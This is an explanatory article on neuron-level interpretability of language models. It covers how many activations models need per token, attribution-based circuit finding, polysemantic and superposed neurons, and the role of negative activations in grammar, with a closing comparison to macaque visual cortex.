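The loss rose by 2.9%. If a model's loss started at 2, it would rise by 0.058, and the probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6% on average, for example from 13.5% to 12.8%.

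Removing so many activations may do little damage because weak contributions partly cancel. Suppose the 320 strong contributions each have size 1, the 3,776 weak ones each have size 0.05, and all point in unrelated directions. Each group's combined size then grows with the square root of the number of contributions in it, giving about 18 for the strong ones and 3 for the weak ones. If the weak contributions all pointed the same way, they would add up to 189, and removing them would probably ruin the model.

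A small rise in average loss can hide greater damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues used double-negative activations, in which the gate and input values are both negative, to restore reasoning in the reduced model. These activations are usually weak, so a rule that keeps only the strongest tends to discard them. Their role in reasoning suggests that some weak activations are important.

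The looped transformers also lost more accuracy on reasoning. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* found that keeping half of the neurons changed accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on two sets of general questions, but lowered it by 2.5 and 2.7 points on school mathematics problems. When one model kept only a quarter of its neurons and could not change the selection after the fourth loop, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 47.6% to 34.4%.

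### A smaller share but a larger number

The Goodfire figures come from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through all of a layer's neurons. inneratom-ai allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token, rather than fixing the number of neurons. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models in each dense family.

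| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number needed still grew about 20-fold (36 × 21.5/37.9), because the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. Between these two models, each doubling of the total number of neurons multiplied the number needed by about 1.8.

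Both sides of the debate can therefore cite the same measurements. Cammarata, whose essay calls neural networks "already clean", and Tigges and colleagues can point to the share of neurons active on any one token, which is smaller in larger models and is the better measure of how selective a model is. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* supports them with its finding that the potential for sparse activity grows with size across several model families. Critics can point to the number of active neurons, which is the better measure of how much there is to explain. Anyone who wanted to explain a prediction neuron by neuron would have to examine 286,000 activations in the largest Gemma 3 model.

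The fixed budget of a 2.9% increase in loss may exaggerate how much the number of neurons needed rises with model size. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller increase. A model with a loss of 3 is allowed an increase of 0.087, but one with a loss of 2 is allowed only 0.058. The larger model may need more neurons just because its limit is stricter.

The share also depends on whether the shared expert is counted. Tigges and colleagues kept the whole shared expert but left it out of their 7.8%. inneratom-ai calculates that, with the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. This fits a shared expert with 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked the neurons of the shared and chosen experts together, the model needed only 12% to stay within the same budget, or about 550 neurons per layer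 instead of 832. Some of the shared expert was therefore dispensable too, but the share was still higher than 7.8%.

### What Goodfire means by a mode

Knowing which neurons are strong on a token does not explain what they do. The same neuron may fire on texts that seem unrelated, so Tigges and colleagues grouped its activations by their function in the model instead of by topic. They traced which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later neurons it affected, and called this small network a subcircuit. They then clustered similar subcircuits, and each cluster is a "mode" of the neuron. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) found that each neuron depends on relatively few neurons in earlier layers, so at least the input side of a subcircuit can be small.

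A mode here means a use of the neuron, not a peak in its activation histogram, so a neuron with one mode can have two peaks, one for "off" and one for "on". A neuron with two modes can have a single "on" peak if both modes produce similar activations. One of Goodfire's examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. If both modes gave activations of about 6, no histogram could separate them.

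Most neurons had either a single mode or one that affected the model far more than the others did, and the rest had only a few modes. These results support the view that a neuron's strong activations have a limited set of functions. A neuron with one clear function may still perform it very rarely, so the results don't imply that neurons activate strongly on most tokens.

### Testing the descriptions

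Goodfire used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Another model then had to use the description in several tests:

- **Detection:** Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage. Accuracy was 95% when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** Predict the neuron's activation token by token where it is highly active. Using the predicted activations recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
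- **Input synthesis:** Write text that activates the neuron. The new text produced stronger activations than any passage in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes detection fairly easy. A judge with the description "Colorado" could do well just by looking for the word, because random passages seldom mention it. Passages about Wyoming or Utah would be a better test of whether the description is precise.

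Simulation is a stricter test because it depends on both when a neuron activates and how strongly. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible reconstruction would recover 0.008 of that, a score of 73% means the predictions recovered about 0.006. But the test covers only high activations, so it provides little evidence about weak ones.

Input synthesis is the best evidence that the descriptions identify what activates a neuron, because the model had to write new text instead of recognising existing examples. The model could still succeed with an incomplete description, though. For example, text full of references to Colorado might activate the example neuron very strongly even if its description left out tornadoes.

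*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, argues that the results depend on the texts used and asks what those texts were. It suggests harder material, such as invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, nonsense, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. A model might likewise need more neurons on unfamiliar text than on ordinary prose.

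### Choosing neurons by attribution

A model needs far fewer neurons for one narrow choice than for predicting text in general. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example pairs two sentence openings, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". The score is how much more likely the model makes "have" than "has".

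They selected neurons by attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to the difference in score:

attribution = (activation on this sentence − activation on its pair) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes with the neuron's activation. The next table uses three made-up neurons to show how the ranking can differ from a ranking by activation strength.

| Neuron | Activation, plural | Activation, singular | Gradient | Attribution |
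|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Z | 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On the plural sentence, X is the strongest neuron and Y the weakest, but Y has by far the highest attribution. X does not distinguish plural from singular. Z does, but its activation has almost no effect on the choice of verb.

A gradient is exact only for very small changes, and activations can differ a lot between two sentences. Arora and colleagues therefore calculate the gradient as if the model's nonlinear steps were multiplications by fixed numbers. For a gated neuron, Swish(g) · v becomes s · g · v, where s is constant for that token. Multiplying both g and v by their gradients would count the whole activation twice, so the method halves the gradient at this step. This worked better than averaging ordinary gradients over ten intermediate points, and it needs one calculation instead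 of ten.

They chose the neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types, and tested them in the original model on 40 new pairs of each. In one test, they kept the chosen neurons and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average:

faithfulness = (score with only the chosen neurons − score with none) / (full model's score − score with none)

Here "none" means that every neuron is set to its average activation. If the full model scores 4, the model with every neuron averaged scores 0, and the model with only the chosen neurons intact scores 3.6, then faithfulness is 0.9. The other test, completeness, measures the same fraction when the chosen neurons are averaged and the rest are kept. A perfect set has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

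About 100 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The 200 may include fewer than 200 different neurons, because a neuron that appears at two positions in the sentence counts as two.

Arora and colleagues' result does not conflict with the hundreds of thousands of neurons that large models need per token, because the tests were different. inneratom-ai set weak activations to zero and required the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. Arora and colleagues held the other neurons at their average activations, which preserve much of what the sentences have in common, and measured only the model's preference between two verb forms.

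The neurons that matter also change within a sentence. For sentences like the one about the secretaries, Arora and colleagues list the top neurons at three positions. Of the 14 at the subject, six also appear at the noun just before the verb, and only one appears at all three positions. The neurons at the subject are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether the noun is plural, while those just before the verb are mostly in the last layers and affect the verb's form.

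Selecting neurons by how strongly they activate can miss such circuits. Arora and colleagues note that an influential earlier study of circuits compared its learned features only with neurons chosen by activation, not with neurons chosen by attribution. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a small exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B, also found that comparing activations across prompts was often informative only after narrowing the comparison to a few neurons with a large effect on the output.

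The same method found small groups of neurons behind a chain of reasoning. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", 257 neurons in the chat version of the model passed the attribution threshold. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

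Such a strong effect from one neuron may not be typical. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

The questions about capitals had no paired sentences, so the attribution was activation times gradient. A neuron that is always on can then score highly without distinguishing one question from another. Twelve neurons, each in a different layer, appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions. Arora and colleagues removed them by hand because they were always active and did not seem to provide task-specific information. These twelve fit the working definition of "dominant" better than any others in the study, and they resemble the "keystone" neurons that *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* found in the same model. With paired sentences, most of the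 twelve neurons' activation would probably cancel out, as it does for neuron X.

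## What strong, weak and negative activations of one neuron mean

Arora and colleagues picked out their "Texas" neurons partly from short descriptions of what each neuron does. Researchers usually base such descriptions on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. These descriptions can miss part of what a neuron does, because weaker activations sometimes mean something different from strong ones and negative activations sometimes matter too.

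### Labelling a neuron from its top examples

To interpret a neuron, researchers usually run the network on a large collection of images or text, find the few dozen inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, and describe what those inputs have in common. They often have a language model write the description, which they can then check with tests such as detection and simulation.

Early attempts to interpret the neurons of language models mostly failed. In 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Cammarata, who started that project, reports that only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure. That year, Anthropic also scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

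One weakness of the procedure is that the top examples are a tiny sample of a neuron's activations. If a neuron is active on 1% of the tokens in a 10-billion-token text, it has 100 million activations, and the strongest 20 are 0.00002% of them.

The sample is also biased. Suppose a neuron responds to two topics, and its activations for each are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Topic A occurs a million times with a mean activation of 8, and topic B occurs 10 million times with a mean of 5. About 1,350 of the activations for A are above 11, but the expected number for B is 0.01. The top 20 examples would all be about A, even though B causes 91% of the activations.

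A list of the highest activations also leaves out every negative one. ReLU neurons have no negative activations, but about half of the large activations were negative in the Gemma neuron that Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted. The list shows only what activates a neuron, which can differ from what the neuron adds to the running state.

### The cat-and-car neuron

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, which activates strongly for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

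The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition. If a network has more features to represent than neurons, training can put unrelated features in the same neuron, which does little harm as long as they rarely occur together. On this view, the combination of features in any one neuron is close to arbitrary, so researchers have to separate them before they can study them, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

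Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, but now argues that researchers misread it and that neuron 4e:55 detects a shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes two changes in method that led to this conclusion.

Among other changes, Cammarata's team modified feature visualisation, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise a neuron's activation. The resulting image can contain details that have little to do with the neuron. InceptionV1's training data includes many photographs of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur tended to appear and made the neuron look like an animal detector. The team kept the algorithm closer to the way real images activate the network.

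The team also looked at the images that suppress the neuron most, which form its negative pole. The neuron was activated by sharp V shapes, including fox faces, jets of flame, pointed car fronts and the spray from fireboats, and suppressed by round shapes, including round faces, balls and wheels.

The negative activations are good evidence for the new reading. If the neuron detected cats and cars, there would be no reason for round things to suppress it, and wheels, as parts of cars, should if anything activate it. Images that separate shape from object would test the new reading further. If this reading is right, a cat curled into a ball should not activate the neuron, but a V-shaped roof should.

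InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so the negative values exist only before the activation function. Later layers receive 0 for a round shape and for anything else that does not activate the neuron. The negative values therefore help researchers work out what the neuron detects, but the network cannot use them to distinguish round shapes from other images.

Cammarata's team also re-examined a group of InceptionV1 neurons that seemed to mix cars with dogs, which Cammarata and Chris Olah had originally presented as an example of superposition. After tracing gradients and ablating connections, the team concluded that the neurons detect objects that face the camera and have matching sides. The signal for a car passes through these neurons and then splits between the car and dog circuits. Feature visualisation had produced only dogs because dogs far outnumber cars in the training data.

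### Functions that spread by related steps

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's function spreads through related steps during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". Without the middle step, "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated.

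A chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, which weakens this explanation. An illustration in 高's report goes from rapeseed flowers to yellow objects, round objects, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. The order in which responses appear during training is better evidence than the final list, because superposition does not explain why the intermediate steps would come first. Cammarata reports that the pattern has held wherever it was possible to watch neurons develop. Retraining a network from different random weights would be another test, because arbitrary combinations should change from one run to the next.

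Cammarata also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons, by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The layer has no skip connection, so information could not go around it. According to 高, one of the ten neurons covered curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two others covered circles. The neurons' functions had become broader but did not combine unrelated things.

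This result is only limited evidence against superposition. Sharing a neuron works best for features that rarely occur together, but curves and circles are common in photographs and often appear in the same one. A layer that detects rarer things, such as particular objects, would be a stronger test.

### What the 90% figure counts

From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

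The 90% figure counts poles separately, so a neuron with one function for positive activations and an unrelated one for negative activations still counts as two poles with one main function each. If a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9²) have one main function at each pole. The share with only one function overall could be much lower.

The estimate also depends on the audit's cutoff for weak activations. Cammarata says that including weaker activations mostly adds meanings related to the neuron's main subject. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Among strong activations, Cammarata puts the share without arbitrary mixtures at about 97%, though from fairly small samples.

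Errors in the tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One tool reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it examined only the text before each activation. In many of those cases, the neuron was active because the next word was "boat".

DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes the clearest test of the descriptions. For 200 randomly chosen neurons, an AI agent used the existing descriptions to write texts that should activate each neuron and similar texts that should not. Of the texts meant to activate a neuron, 76% did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. Useless descriptions would give equal rates, so these clearly had predictive value. However, the 76% covers only the descriptions that the team could properly evaluate.

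DeepTech深科技 also cautions that a description can make accurate predictions without covering everything a neuron does. Suppose 60% of a neuron's strong activations come from one topic and 40% from another, and the description mentions only the first. Every text an agent writes from this description could activate the neuron, but the description would explain only 60% of its strong activations.

### The case for polysemantic neurons

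Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Another is that the network represents each feature as a combination of neurons, even though it has enough neurons for all of them. For example, two neurons could represent features A and B like this:

neuron 1 = 0.7A + 0.7B

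neuron 2 = 0.7A − 0.7B

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A present | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only B present | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Both neurons respond to both features, but a later layer can still recover A by adding the two activations and B by subtracting them. Someone who labelled neuron 2 from its highest activations would conclude that it detects A and miss B. By Cammarata's measure, neuron 2 has two clean poles, but it can't be fully understood without neuron 1.

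*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the combinations of neurons along which the activations vary most. Explanations based on principal components reflected the network's behaviour more completely than those based on individual neurons and were easier to understand, which is evidence that such combinations matter.

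This does not necessarily contradict Cammarata, who blames the messy later layers of early image networks on their design. In the original studies, almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. With a modern design, the same training data and a similar size, 99% to 100% were. We may therefore learn little about newer networks from AlexNet results.

Even Cammarata's colleagues do not claim that every neuron has one meaning, and Tigges and colleagues state that some are genuinely polysemantic. They argue that the count depends on what one treats as a single concept, because seemingly unrelated inputs can share something that only becomes clear from the neuron's role in the model. In their results, stronger activations were easier to describe precisely.

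*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) proposes a compromise in which something like superposition occurs in the running state but not in the neurons. Superposition is more necessary in the running state because all layers share its limited space. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the running state has 4,096 positions, while each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons of its own.

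Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. With 100 other features active at once, the noise on any one feature would be about 10/64 (16%) of its normal strength. If the neurons added similar noise in every layer, the errors could build up, and Linsefors doubts that correcting them would be worthwhile. As further evidence, a method for splitting a model's weights into separate parts found fewer active parts in the neuron layers than there were neurons.

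People replying directly to the 90% claim have so far questioned the methods more than the figure. The reply by testingthewaters is about the choice of texts. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the claim directly.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Two unrelated inputs can require the same next word, so Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the running state. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

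Their clearest example is the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neuron whose gate is open only when its activation is negative, neuron 2760 in layer 28. It helps the model produce the word "John" in two unrelated contexts: John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and the question of who wrote the fourth Gospel. It works like this:

1. A prompt about either subject opens the neuron's gate, and the input value is negative.
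2. The activation is therefore negative.
3. The neuron multiplies its output vector w by this negative number, so it adds a multiple of −w to the running state.
4. The direction −w makes "John" more likely as the next word.

Suppose the gate value is 2, the input value is −3, and each unit of w lowers the score for "John" by 0.5. The activation is −5.3, which raises the score by about 2.6. If the gate value is −2 instead, the activation is 0.7, which lowers the score by about 0.4.

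A list of this neuron's highest activations would contain only cases where the gate was closed and the neuron did very little. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John" either.

The neuron is polysemantic in terms of its inputs, since password cracking has nothing to do with the Gospels. But its output has one function, because predicting the next word doesn't depend on which John the text is about.

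The 1% figure is a share of cases rather than neurons. A neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative never adds both at once, so the figure does not mean that 99% of neurons have only one function.

It also depends on how well researchers can read an output vector. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which translates directions in a model's intermediate layers into words. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output of a calculation changes with each input. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions.

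Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions distort the average. If nine positions give a rate of 1 and a tenth gives 21, the average is 3. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. Noise could make the 1% figure too high by adding unrelated words to a reading, or too low by hiding a second concept.

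If descriptions of neurons are accurate, we should be able to choose a useful neuron from its description alone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested this by using neurons to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons from their top examples, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, without training on labelled texts.

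The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the running state also changed the models' behaviour about as effectively as trained methods. These results are good evidence that descriptions based on strong activations apply to new text, but they provide less evidence about weak activations. Information in weaker activations or in other neurons may explain some of the gap between the chosen neurons and trained classifiers.

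### Different concepts at different strengths

In the example with topics A and B, the strength of an activation showed which topic was more likely. Haider and colleagues found something similar when they sorted texts by category, and built a method called NeuronLens on it. As before, their "neurons" are positions in the running state. For each concept, NeuronLens assigns a range of activations around the neuron's average for that concept:

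range = from μ − τσ to μ + τσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on texts about the concept, and τ sets the width of the range. Suppose activations for business news have a mean of 0, those for sports news have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the share of each topic's activations that falls in the business range.

| τ | Business range | Business texts in range | Sports texts in range |
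|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 68% | 16% |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | 95% | 50% |

A wider range of activations includes more examples of the right concept but also more of the wrong one. Because the distributions overlap, a single activation makes one concept more likely but doesn't identify the concept with certainty.

Haider and colleagues give two examples from Llama-3.2-3B. Neuron 1525 is mainly associated with science and technology news. Texts near the middle of its activation range were about microprocessors and similar subjects. Those near the top mixed technology with business, such as Wi-Fi pricing plans, and those near the bottom included a story about genes and marathon running. Neuron 2587 is mainly associated with business, but the texts near the top of its range were about technology companies. A label based only on the highest activations would be misleading for both neurons, although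 the paper shows just three short texts for each part of the range.

They also report that many neurons are among the most active for more than one concept. In GPT-2, they took the 30% of neurons with the highest activations for positive film reviews and the 30% with the highest for negative ones, and the two groups overlapped by more than 60%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 30%. But a neuron that is always strongly active would be in both groups without representing either kind of review, so the overlap is weak evidence that these neurons have several meanings.

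Interventions give stronger evidence. Haider and colleagues tried to remove one concept from a model, either by masking whole neurons or by masking them only when their activations fell within the concept's range. Masking by range reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 in Llama. Some of this advantage comes from changing fewer activations, but the comparison is still informative where both methods suppress the target concept about equally well.

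The separation between concepts also depends on depth. In GPT-2, the distributions for different concepts overlapped heavily in the early layers and were distinct in later ones, starting at about the fifth or sixth layer.

### Negative values and grammar

The most detailed evidence that negative values matter comes from *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, which studies "Wasserstein neurons". To find them, the researchers rescaled each neuron's pre-activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the resulting distribution was from a standard Gaussian. The neurons with the largest distances, usually the top 1% in a layer, are the Wasserstein neurons.

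To measure how far apart a neuron maps similar inputs, the researchers used a "mapping difficulty" score, calculated over random pairs of inputs:

mapping difficulty = average of [ (output difference / median output difference) / (input distance / largest input distance) ]

If two inputs are a tenth as far apart as the most distant pair and their outputs differ by three times the median, those two inputs contribute 3 / 0.1 = 30 to the average.

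Neuron 5176 in Pythia 1.4B shows what such a neuron can distinguish. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs from randomly chosen tokens and examined the ten pairs that the neuron separated most relative to the distance between the two tokens. The tokens in these pairs were mostly grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs, the neuron's pre-activations were negative for both tokens.

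GELU preserves part of the difference between two negative pre-activations. It turns −0.5 into −0.15 and −3 into −0.004, so the word with the more negative pre-activation has the weaker activation. ReLU would turn both into 0, and the researchers found no comparable negative structure in OPT 1.3B, which uses ReLU.

To test whether models use these differences, the researchers changed only the negative pre-activations of the Wasserstein neurons in every layer:

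a′ = max(a, 0)

Positive pre-activations stayed the same. In gated models, the change applied to the gate value. For example, with an input value of 10, gate values of −1 and −5 normally give activations of −2.7 and −0.3, but after the change both give 0.

One comparison group contained the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The other contained enough of the neurons with the most nearly Gaussian activations to raise the model's perplexity by the same amount. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so doubling it means raising the loss by 0.69. The second group is more useful for studying grammar because it shows whether grammar suffers more than expected from the general damage.

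| Model | Wasserstein neurons changed when perplexity doubled | Most Gaussian neurons needed to match the effect of changing 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | about 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | about 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5% | about 20% |

The grammar tests used pairs of sentences that differ only slightly, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and measured how often the model gave the correct one a higher probability. One test had 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and the other had about 350,000 pairs. Changing 1% of the neurons caused large drops in accuracy when they were Wasserstein neurons, but not when they came from either comparison group, even when the overall damage was the same. Llama and Mistral lost more accuracy than Qwen.

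As expected, Llama also became worse than with the matched group at predicting determiners such as "the", auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation, but not nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Changing the early layers had the largest effect. Changing only the first four layers raised the error rate by 20% for words such as "ever", which normally need a negative context.

As with other zero ablations, setting the negative values to zero may do some of its damage by removing a constant contribution that later layers rely on. Replacing the negative values with their average would test this. But losing a constant contribution would not obviously harm grammar more than other abilities, so the matched comparison is still good evidence that the negative values carry grammatical information.

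These results don't necessarily conflict with the small effect of removing the weakest 92% of activations in Goodfire's model, because a negative gate value can still produce a strong activation. If the input value is 20, the activation can be as strong as −5.6, and a rule that keeps the strongest activations would probably keep it. The two experiments also used different models.

A neuron of this kind could easily count as recessive. If "active" means having a positive pre-activation, a neuron that distinguishes "for" from "the" by two different negative values is inactive on both words.

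### Suppression in the visual cortex

Some neurons in the brain also respond in both directions. In recordings from macaque monkeys, many cells in the visual areas V1 and V4 were active even when the animals looked at a blank grey screen. One feature raised a cell's activity above this baseline and a different feature lowered it, with gradual responses in between. To find these features, researchers trained a model of each cell and used it to predict the cell's response to 1.2 million photographs. The images that suppressed a cell most shared particular features, so low activity did not just mean that the preferred feature was missing.

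A biological neuron cannot have a negative firing rate, but a drop below its resting rate can serve the same purpose as a negative activation. If a neuron fires 10 times a second at rest and 4 times a second when suppressed, the cells it connects to receive 6 fewer signals a second than usual, which is similar to an activation of −6. A neuron that is silent at rest cannot do this because its firing rate is already zero.

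Selectivity varied continuously across the cells in both areas, so they did not form two separate groups. Cells with low baselines were often highly selective, and cells with high baselines tended to respond in both directions.
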